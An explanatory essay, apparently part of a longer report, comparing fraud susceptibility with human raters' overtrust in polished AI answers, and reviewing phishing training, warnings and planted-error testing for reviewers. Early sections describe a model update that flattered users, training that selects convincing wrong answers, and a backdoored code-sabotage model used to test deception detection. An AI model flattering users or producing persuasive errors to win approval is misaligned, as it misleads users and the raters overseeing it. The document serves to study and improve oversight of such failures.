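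This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, and it said that changes involving memory and newer data may also have contributed. There is reasonably good evidence that user approval played a part, but how much it contributed is unknown.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

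The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up data will flatter them, and a trial that counts thumbs-up will make the flattery look like an improvement. The expert testers could notice a fault that the trial missed, even if they could not name it, because they judged the model's behaviour against the company's written principles. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

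### Persuasive errors without a deceiver

Selecting the answers that raters like best is enough to produce a model that flatters them, even though nobody at OpenAI set out to build one and nothing in the training formula refers to deception. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a question, each with a 30 percent chance of being polished, and a system keeps the one that raters would like best. If raters prefer polished answers, the system keeps a polished error whenever at least one of the eight is polished, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. The system does this by discarding plain answers, without making any answer more polished.

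A scammer can improve a letter in the same way. They could send eight versions, keep the one that brings in the most money and vary it again, without learning why it works. If scammers copied one another's successful letters, letters across the whole trade would become more persuasive. The scammer wants to mislead the target, while the developer wants the rater to judge correctly, but persuasive wording survives in both cases because it is selected only by how people respond to it.

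The lack of intent may also make misleading answers harder to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in that activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. A model trained to sabotage code in this way must somehow represent the trigger internally, while a model that has merely drifted towards convincing wrong answers may contain nothing that marks them as wrong.

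### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid raters' mistakes by rewarding correctness directly where a program can check it. They can compare a maths answer with a known solution, run tests on code or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. In the worked example, this would reduce the weight on polish from 0.6 to zero. Wrong answers would then earn the same reward whether polished or plain, and the polished share would stay at 30 percent.

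Wen and colleagues tried this on a smaller set of 160 questions, rewarding the correct option in the reading task and passing every test in programming. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had under the earlier rewards. In the reading task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded good ones, and many readers said they were unsure. An unconvincing explanation may be safer than a convincing one when the answer is wrong, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to understand a correct answer.

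An automatic check can miss faults it doesn't test for. The two easy tests in the original programming experiment were also an automatic check, and training against them produced programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The full sets averaged 34 tests per problem, but even they can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, and a program that passes them may still be hard to read or maintain.

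Checks can also encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers would have to deduct points for wrong answers to make admitting ignorance worthwhile.

Adding a correctness check to raters' approval is not enough either. Suppose the check doubles the weight on correctness in the worked example from 1.0 to 2.0, while the weight on polish stays at 0.6. A correct plain answer would then beat a wrong polished one by a much wider margin. But on questions the model cannot answer, none of its answers would earn the extra points, so training would still make about 90 percent of its wrong answers polished. To prevent that, developers would have to remove approval from the reward on such questions or reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know.

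Many tasks have no automatic check. A program cannot settle whether advice about a quarrel is wise, whether a summary has left out the most important point or whether a business plan is sound. Some outcomes, such as whether a forecast was right or a medical treatment worked, become known only months or years after training. Other tasks can be checked only in part. A program could compare a yes-or-no answer about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril to a pharmacist's, but it could not easily tell whether the reply explained the risk to the kidneys clearly enough for a worried patient to act on it. Developers still need a person or an AI to judge that, and AI judges have biases of their own.

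## Where the comparison with fraud holds and where it fails

People will have to keep judging the answers that no program can check, but safeguards that work against scammers may not help them and may even do harm. Fraud-prevention advice is meant for anxious or hopeful people dealing with a criminal who wants something from them and whose offer is probably bad. None of this describes a rater comparing two answers about ibuprofen.

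### A scammer adapts, but a model repeats its habits

A scammer can change the story when a target objects, as the one posing as an American general did when the victim questioned the travel plans. Research on sycophancy shows that a model also adjusts to the user. But its tendencies come from many past judgments of other answers, and nobody is steering it towards the person judging the current answer.

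The contrast is weaker for industrial-scale scams. About 87 percent of workers in romance-baiting operations handle the early conversations, which Gressel and colleagues describe as repetitive and scripted. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam text messages using Reddit data, found that more than 95 percent of the messages were similar in meaning but not in sentence structure. Scammers seem to reword a limited stock of stories, which makes the messages hard for automatic filters to catch.

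Scammers can change their methods in response to warnings, so a list of warning signs goes out of date. If banks tell customers to distrust requests for gift cards, for example, scammers can ask for cryptocurrency. A model's errors do not change when reviewers learn about them. A model that tends to leave out side effects will probably keep doing so until its developer updates it. Reviewers can therefore keep a record of a model's typical errors and look for those first, provided they retest the record after each update.

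Another piece of fraud advice is to ask what the sender stands to gain. This helps against someone who claims to be a police officer and wants gift cards. It doesn't help a rater choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model, because neither answer has a motive behind it that would show whether it is right.

### Fear, hope and affection

Daniel paid because he was afraid of arrest, and romance scam victims pay for someone they love. A rater usually has no personal stake in the answer, so compliance rates from fraud studies don't carry over. The response to Yu and colleagues' fake government agency, for example, doesn't predict how many raters would approve a wrong answer. Advice to calm down before acting also helps raters less, because a pause benefits them only if they use it to check something.

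How much this difference matters depends on how emotion works in a scam, and few experiments have induced emotion directly. If fear mainly cuts people's thinking short, a three-minute timer could impair a calm rater's judgment in a similar way. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a time limit alone made people worse at recognising threatening scams. If fear instead makes people desperate to escape a threat, rating has no equivalent.

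Research on emotion in scams probably applies better to users than to hired raters, because a user worried about their own kidneys may badly want the chatbot to say that ibuprofen is safe.

### When most items are good

Most unsolicited offers of easy money are bad, so a person who rejects them all loses very little. Rejecting every output of a strong model would lose more, because most of them are usable. Suppose a wary judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 rejects 84 percent of bad items and 50 percent of good ones. The table applies this judge to two hypothetical sets of 1,000 items.

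| | Unsolicited offers | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items in the pile | 950 | 20 |
| Bad items rejected | 798 | 17 |
| Good items rejected | 25 | 490 |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 3% | 97% |

The judge is equally skilled and suspicious in both columns. Nearly every rejection of an offer is right, but the judge rejects half of the good AI outputs to catch 17 errors. That would be worthwhile only if those errors could do great harm.

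A mistaken rejection also creates more work with AI. Someone who hangs up on a genuine call from their bank can ring the bank back, while a reviewer who rejects a sound output has to redo it or ask for another. This extra work can discourage people from rejecting outputs. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one missed more of the wrong figures than people who could reject a figure with just a click. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

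About 1,200 of the participants in the same experiment had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones rejected more correct figures but missed fewer wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. This is only limited support for general suspicion, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, and suspicion improves accuracy when errors are that common.

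Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures than a trusting colleague, but also rejects 5 points more of the right ones. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is 3.6 points higher. If two in 100 are wrong, it is 4.7 points lower. An organisation that hired sceptics because of this study might therefore get worse results from a good model. It would do better to ask staff to be more suspicious on the kinds of question where the model often fails.

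Suspicion also can't make up for missing knowledge. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions to count.

### Why some scammers prefer an unbelievable story

Scammers also have to worry about base rates. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines a website's collection of emails that offered a share of a hidden fortune. The money supposedly came from Nigeria in 51 percent of them and from another West African country in 34 percent. Many people already associated Nigeria with scams by then, and the scammers could easily have claimed to be in Switzerland instead.

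Herley's explanation starts from costs. Sending the first email is almost free, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. Some people who reply will eventually pay, and Herley calls them viable targets. Others will write back for a while, realise what is happening and stop. These are the scammer's false positives, because they take up time and yield nothing. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if:

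Share of targets who are viable > C ÷ (G + C)

Here C is the cost of pursuing one target, and G is the net gain from a viable one. If 1 percent of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C for pursuing everyone to be profitable. A scammer who can't expect gains that large needs a way to avoid the other 99 percent. An absurd first email works because people who would have backed out later delete it at once.

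Suppose each correspondence costs the scammer $20 in time, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 8 | 5 |
| Money received | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of the correspondence | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$4,000 | +$8,000 |

The absurd email finds fewer victims but makes money, while the believable one attracts so many doubters that it loses money. The problem gets worse as viable targets become rarer. In one case Herley models, a tenfold drop in their share of the population cuts the number of victims a scammer can profitably find a thousandfold.

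Herley's theory fits a pattern in the emails, but he did not test it by sending out two versions or looking at any scammer's accounts. Scammers also copy one another, as the Exeter researchers noted, which could have kept Nigeria in the emails without anyone working out why it paid. The theory also covers only the opening message. Once a target replies, the scammer needs convincing documents and excuses.

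Cheap AI could change the calculation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which studies whether AI models will run a delivery-fee scam on an online marketplace, notes that an AI scammer still has to pay for the tokens used in every conversation. The scam is profitable only if tokens are very cheap, most targets pay, or the targets who pay send large amounts. In the example above, the believable email becomes more profitable once a correspondence costs less than about $6.67. Scammers can also screen people during the conversation, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), which discusses AI agents that pose as victims to get information from scammers.

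There is no proof yet that AI has made opening messages more believable. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* reports that scams that ask for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely available. But ready-made phishing kits were spreading at the same time, and Gressel and colleagues had received no reports of AI running a romance-baiting scam from start to finish.

An absurd email can help a scammer by putting careful readers off, but a developer who trains a model for approval gains nothing from losing those readers. Training therefore tends to remove the oddities that would make them suspicious of a wrong answer. Absurdity is still a good reason to delete an email, but a reviewer who looks only for absurdity in AI output will miss most of the polished errors.

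### Finding out about the mistake

Many scam victims eventually learn that they were wrong, when the prize never arrives or the trading platform refuses a withdrawal. Some never realise, but missing money is hard to overlook. A rater who prefers the worse of two AI outputs has no such loss to notice, because the harm falls on a future user after the rater has moved on to the next pair.

Raters therefore can't rely on experience to correct their habits, and someone else has to tell them how reliable the system is. In an experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game show transcripts and judged who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and nobody had told them so, they did worse than they would have alone. Their accuracy recovered after they learned how good the AI was. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew its quality. This suggests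 that an organisation could help reviewers by publishing the system's measured error rate for each type of task, even if it can't say which answers were wrong.

### Distrust of machines

Showing people a system's errors may lead them to abandon it even when it performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, for example of how successful business students had been, based on details from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Participants chose whether to stake their bonus on the model or on a human forecaster, usually themselves. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how the human had performed, some saw both and some saw neither.

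The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the tasks about students, and 90 to 97 percent more in a task about air travel. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model outperform the human. Even they chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform, in three of the four relevant studies. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

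Later writers often cited this as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had seen neither the model nor the human perform mostly chose the model. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it was other people's average guess. On the 0-to-1 scale of influence that Sah and colleagues used, the estimate scored 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

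Even a weight of 0.45 was probably too low, since the estimate averaged the guesses of 415 people and deserved more weight than any one person's. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts followed algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, so expert reviewers may be the most likely to reject good advice, even though they know more.

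The two sets of results are compatible if people start out favourable to algorithms and turn against them after seeing mistakes. Raters who get no feedback would then tend to stay favourable. Beck and colleagues' experiment fits this. Whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to people's later judgments, perhaps because people had to notice those early errors themselves.

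Aversion also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that was close to zero in the most recent years. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Someone might therefore accept a chatbot's sales forecast but discount equally good advice about their own medicines.

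People can also reject advice and still be affected by it. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld tested this with 440 people in an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. According to Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, each participant talked briefly with another player, decided how much money to give them and predicted how much that player had given in return. Participants then saw a supposed AI estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction, and could revise their answer.

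People in the new experiment were less confident after seeing the AI's advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. AI made people much more confident on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, but there it supplied an answer that many people lacked rather than contradicting one they had already given. Every participant in the new experiment saw advice, so part of the drop in confidence could have come from being asked twice.

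Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 percent moved towards the advice when they were unsure, compared with 14 percent when they were sure. However, the advice was scripted, and the money-sharing game is very different from reviewing AI outputs.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence, and that low confidence poorly matched to the AI's accuracy led them to reject correct advice. Telling reviewers to trust AI less would address only the first problem.

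### What fraud research supports

Despite these differences, people in both cases keep relying on cues that no longer indicate whether something is true. This can happen without a deceiver, strong emotion or a high rate of bad items, as long as readers can't check the content and the cue has become easy to produce.

Phishing research supports the comparison most directly, because scammers can copy the official-looking web domains and good spelling that people trust. Experiments in which people sort messages did not use AI outputs, but the task is similar enough to a reviewer's job that the findings on time limits and the prevalence effect are useful.

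Other fraud findings are only superficially similar to overtrust in AI outputs. Early payouts from a fake trading platform resemble a model's good record, but only the model's record is real evidence of reliability. Shared religion, months of courtship and threats of arrest involve relationships or fears that are absent from a rating task. Victims who pay despite their doubts are acting against their own judgment, which is a different problem from misjudging a text.

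Some fraud evidence, such as the prize-letter experiments on signs of authority, counts against the idea that polish misleads people. The claim that it misleads raters therefore has to rest mainly on studies of AI outputs, such as Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with longer explanations.

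## Training, warnings and planted tests

Banks, employers and consumer groups mostly fight fraud by teaching potential victims how scams work, warning them about particular dangers, or sending them fake scams to see who responds. A company that employs raters or reviewers could use the same methods with them, and trials of these methods in fraud prevention give some idea of how well they would work.

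### Warning people in advance

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reports little evidence on whether such campaigns work, but it describes a few experiments. In one, volunteers called 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Those who heard a warning about telemarketing fraud were less susceptible to a mock sales call within the next five days.

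Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tried longer delays with 895 past fraud victims. Volunteers warned some of them about a particular scam, warned others about a different one, and asked a control group about television. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a researcher rang participants two or four weeks later and offered, for a $279 fee, to help them apply for a federal grant. The caller asked whether they would accept a package containing information and an invoice, but didn't ask for bank details.

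Both warnings reduced the number of people who accepted without hesitation. The warning about the same scam worked only at two weeks, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four. Perhaps people who heard about a different scam had to draw a more general lesson, which they remembered for longer, but the experiment didn't test this.

The different-scam warning lasted longer but had a weaker effect on what people did. It led more people to accept the package sceptically, which means they would still receive the invoice, whereas the same-scam warning led more people to refuse outright. Because the researchers measured responses to a mock scam, general wariness of callers could also explain the results.

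*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* is a Japanese study of scam prevention. Its title implies that a warning helps only people who think it through, which a rater with three minutes per answer may not do.

### A lesson that needed repeating

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short lesson helps people tell frauds from honest offers (*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*). Of about 2,000 American adults, a third watched a three-minute video about five techniques that investment fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns and creating urgency. Another third read the same material, and the rest got no lesson. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one.

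Three months later, half of the people who had received the lesson got it again in the other format. After six months, everyone rated the original offers and some new ones.

| | Willingness to invest in frauds | Willingness to invest in legitimate offers |
|---|---|---|
| At once, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| At once, after the lesson | 3.0 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
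| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The lesson immediately made people much less willing to invest in the frauds, and only a small part of this effect came from a general reluctance to invest. After six months, the effect had disappeared among people who had received only the lesson. Those who had also received the reminder were less willing to invest in the frauds than people with no lesson, but about as willing to invest in the legitimate offers. Burke and colleagues conclude that education made people more discerning.

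The training helped, but not enough to make people good judges of the offers. Six months later, even those who had received a reminder were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers. They put the chance of losing money at 31 percent for the frauds and 38 percent for the legitimate offers. It is unclear whether two lessons are better than one, because people with the reminder had last seen the material three months before the final test, and the others six months before.

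At six months, nearly all the benefit of the reminder went to people in the upper two-thirds for cognitive ability. Those in the bottom third who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the frauds than similar people who had received no lesson. A company that trains its raters with a written guide should therefore test whether the guide helps all of them.

Some training merely makes people more suspicious. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) gave people in Kenya common tips for spotting scams and found that they recognised more scams but also flagged more genuine messages as scams. A test that used only scams would have missed these false alarms and made the training look successful.

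### Messages that everybody gets

Burke and colleagues knew that people had received the lesson, but a bank can't be sure that its customers read its messages. Jensen and colleagues studied a warning that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent through its online banking portal in September 2020, mainly to clients over 40. The bank warned that criminals were posing on the phone as the police, the tax authorities and others, and told clients to hang up if a caller asked for personal information or login codes.

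The researchers had data on 1,447 clients, including all 247 of the bank's known fraud victims from the six months before and after the message. They compared how fraud changed over time among clients who did and didn't get the warning, and also compared clients just above and just below the age of 40. They found no significant effect with either method, even though 149 of the 247 cases were telephone scams of the kind the message described.

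A modest benefit is still possible. The comparison around the age of 40 included only 37 fraud cases, and the researchers didn't know how many clients had opened the message. They also quote a fraud expert at the bank who thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers claiming to be from it.

People are less likely to miss a warning that appears during a payment, but they can easily dismiss it. In interviews reported in *Mental States*, about 53 percent of scam victims said they had seen a warning from the payment platform while sending the money, and 35 percent had skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice that had nothing to do with them, or a fault in the platform. About 12 percent asked the scammer why it had appeared.

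Because the interviews covered only victims and not people whom a warning had stopped, these figures don't show that payment warnings fail. But they suggest why a general warning fails with some people. Someone who believes they are paying a real investment firm sees no reason to apply advice about scams. Likewise, a reviewer who thinks an answer about ibuprofen is correct has no particular reason to apply a notice about AI errors to it.

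### "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbots often carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such notices had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a notice did not change how far they followed its advice. This may be because the students already knew that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

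A notice that appears on every answer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can't help them choose what to check. It could still make them more suspicious of everything, or persuade them to check more.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more useful than a general notice. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that 15 of those errors are among the 200 answers about drug doses and interactions, and that a reviewer has time to check 200 answers carefully. A reviewer who checks 200 at random after a general notice will cover about four errors, while one who knows to check the answers about doses and interactions will cover 15.

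Even then, the reviewer has to be able to recognise an error. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that no study in their review compared risky and less risky topics within the same experiment. It isn't known whether people naturally check medical answers more carefully than, say, film trivia, so the safest course is to tell them where the errors are.

### Simulated phishing at a hospital system

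Many employers combine testing with training by sending staff fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The theory is that people learn best just after getting something wrong. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*).

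Each employee received one fake email a month, and the study used ten different emails. The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Both formats dealt either with phishing in general or with the email the person had just fallen for.

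On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The email people received made a far bigger difference, with 1.8 percent clicking on a message about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8 percent clicking on one about a change to vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

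The benefit was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. They completed about the same share of first sessions as of later ones, so repetition doesn't seem to have tired them.

Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who started one but never finished. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. But employees who completed the fixed pages did no better than those who didn't, which is hard to explain if careful people complete every kind of training. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the exercise caused the difference.

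The 1.7-point figure also understates the pages' effect on the employees who saw them, because employees saw a page only after clicking. The share who had clicked rose steadily from about 10 percent after the first month to 56 percent at the end. If roughly 30 percent of the trained groups had seen a page at a typical point in the study, and the whole benefit went to them, their failure rate would have fallen by five or six points. This rough estimate shows how much benefit an employer loses by training only the people who fail.

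Compulsory annual training did no better. Employees in the study who had finished their yearly security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison shows only that recent training was no better than old training. If the course had worked and its effect had then faded, as it did with Burke and colleagues' lesson, the recently trained employees should have clicked less often.

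The study counted how often employees clicked on fake emails, but not how often they ignored or reported genuine ones. It therefore can't show whether trained employees had become better at telling the two apart or just slightly more suspicious of all emails.

### Reminders and repeat clickers

In an earlier 15-month trial, researchers sent fake phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of another organisation. Those who received training after clicking failed later tests more often than those who received none.

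Some of the same researchers then tried to separate the effects of different parts of the training. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Some who clicked received training material, while others received only a message warning of consequences if they failed again. Both groups improved, and the warning worked at least as well as the training. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from reminding people that phishing exists, not from teaching them. Even the most susceptible employees they interviewed found nothing new or useful in the material.

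Other changes to the training made little difference. Sending the material a day later, when the employee might be less busy, worked as well as showing it at once. Rewarding employees for reporting fake emails had no observable benefit, and neither did making the most susceptible ones complete the training.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much better result from compulsory training. They sent more than 13,000 fake emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 related companies during 2024, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. Within six months, the emails' success rate had halved.

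But every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also ranged from a fake notification that fooled 36 percent of recipients to two that fooled nobody. Ho and colleagues warn that when emails differ this much, a falling failure rate may only mean that later ones were easier to spot. The randomised trials are therefore better evidence, although none combined compulsory training with monthly tests for a year.

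Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of fake emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who hadn't.

Most of that gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click than others. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a friendly page with no penalty may teach people that clicking is safe. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of clicking from the effect of the page.

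The design of the page was associated with whether people clicked again. When the page had none of the features the researchers examined, one click raised the chance of another by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points if the page explained which emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited, and close to zero if it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email did slightly worse than pages that didn't.

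The university hadn't assigned these pages at random. The pages about emotions appeared only after emails that played on curiosity, and people who had clicked on such emails were less likely to click again anyway. The type of email could therefore explain part of the difference. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who writes feedback for raters, because the obvious feedback is a copy of the answer with its faults marked in red.

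### Practice for raters

Raters could get far more practice than these employees, who received one fake email a month and got feedback only after a mistake, which is a slow way to learn. A rater could judge 40 practice answers in a morning and find out after each one whether their judgment was right.

Two experiments described earlier suggest that quick feedback can help. People in Unkelbach's study learned to stop treating easy reading as a sign of truth when feedback showed that it wasn't. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received immediate feedback and payment for correct answers were much better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. That is the closest test with AI outputs, but it didn't separate the effects of feedback and payment, and participants could solve its puzzles by thinking a little longer.

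Feedback about ibuprofen is different, because a rater can't work out the pharmacology by thinking longer. A rater who learns that the polished answer was wrong has learned one fact about one pair of drugs, and the next question may be about warfarin and antibiotics. Feedback would probably be more useful if it also included a check that would have exposed the error, such as looking up the two drugs in an interaction database, because the rater can repeat that check with unfamiliar drugs.

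Hydari and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of practice items matters too. After someone clicked on one email, the estimated chance of clicking on the next rose by 11.1 points when the two used identical persuasion tactics and by 4.1 points when they shared none. People may be vulnerable to particular kinds of message, so a practice set that contains only invented citations could miss a rater's tendency to trust confident summaries.

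Practice on a model's actual past errors should stay relevant until the developer updates the model, but a warning about last year's scam may already be out of date.

### Planting errors among real work

Practice takes place away from the job, and people know they are being tested. To find out how they judge real work, an organisation can plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the real items. Companies that buy labelled data often hide questions with known answers among a worker's ordinary tasks. Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

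A seeded error has to be as well written as the good answers around it. If it contains clumsy sentences or an absurd claim, the test measures whether reviewers notice clumsiness. One method is to change a single important fact in a correct, polished answer, then have an expert confirm that the new version is wrong. For the ibuprofen question, the writer could keep the headings and confident tone and change only the conclusion.

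The organisation should also plant answers that it knows to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With both kinds, it can work out the reviewer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of faulty answers rejected) − z(share of sound answers rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 69 percent about 0.5 and 16 percent about −1. The table compares two hypothetical training courses.

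| | Faulty answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| After a course that only makes people suspicious | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| After a course that makes them better judges | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

Both courses raise the share of errors caught by the same amount, but one nearly doubles the amount of sound work that reviewers reject. A manager who counted only missed errors would think the courses equally good.

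Testing raters who compare two answers requires planted pairs instead. The imaginary raters described earlier preferred a correct plain answer to a wrong plain one 73 percent of the time, and to a wrong polished one 60 percent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so the gaps here are about 1.0 and 0.4. The difference, 0.6, is the weight the raters give to polish. A developer could measure this with a few hundred planted pairs before training a reward model on the raters' judgments.

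### Why planted errors measure better than they teach

The fake emails at UC San Diego Health did little to change employees' behaviour, but they were useful for measuring it. The organisation learned that more than half of its staff clicked on at least one within eight months, that staff were far more likely to fall for a message about vacation than one about a password, and that its annual training course made no visible difference.

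Seeded errors are useful in the same way because the organisation knows how many there are. When a reviewer misses a real error, usually nobody finds out, so the organisation can't tell a careful reviewer of good work from a careless reviewer of bad work. Seeded errors make it possible to estimate how many real errors got through:

Estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of seeded errors caught

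The reviewer in the earlier example catches 31 percent of polished errors, and so notices about six of the 20 real ones. If the seeded errors are equally polished, the reviewer will catch about 31 percent of those too, and the formula will give 19 real errors. That means about 13 got through, close to the true figure of 14. If the seeded errors are clumsy, the same reviewer will catch about 69 percent of them. The formula will then give nine real errors, and the organisation will think only three got through.

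Teaching is harder because the reviewer has to apply what they learned from one error to a different one. Telling a reviewer that they missed a planted error about ibuprofen will help them catch other errors only if they missed it for lack of a habit they can reuse, not because they didn't know enough about the drug. Each reviewer also gets few lessons, because planted errors have to be fairly rare to avoid taking up much of the working day.

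Planted tests can still work as reminders, as the fake emails seem to have done in Lain and colleagues' study. Adding 30 faulty answers to 1,000 that already include 20 would raise the share of faulty answers from 2 percent to nearly 5 percent, which should slightly reduce the tendency to miss rare errors. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments on rare targets suggest a more efficient method. After short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback, people were more willing to report targets even when these became rare and the feedback stopped, but they were no better at seeing them.

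Planting errors can make reviewers think the model is worse than it is and turn against it, as people did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. An organisation that plants errors should therefore tell reviewers it does so, and publish the model's real error rate, excluding the planted errors.

Judging an individual reviewer takes many planted errors. If someone catches 6 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be between 31 and 83 percent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69 percent. An organisation that plants five errors a week in each reviewer's work would need 20 weeks to reach 100 for one person, but only a week to reach 100 across a team of 20. Planted errors are therefore much more useful for finding which kinds of error a team misses than for deciding whom to dismiss.

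The organisation also has to record every planted item. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation must remove it before the answer reaches a patient or customer. It must also keep planted pairs out of the reward model's training data. Otherwise, an error about ibuprofen that was planted as a test could end up in answers given to real users.

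## Delays, independent checks and second reviewers

Planted errors can show that a reviewer misses polished mistakes, but the next one still goes to the same reviewer. Banks have a similar problem with customers who ignore warnings. Some of their newer safeguards work even when the customer still believes the scammer, because the bank delays the payment, checks it against information the scammer doesn't control, or bears the loss. Most of these measures have a counterpart in rating and review, though researchers have tested only some of the counterparts.

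### Holding a suspicious payment

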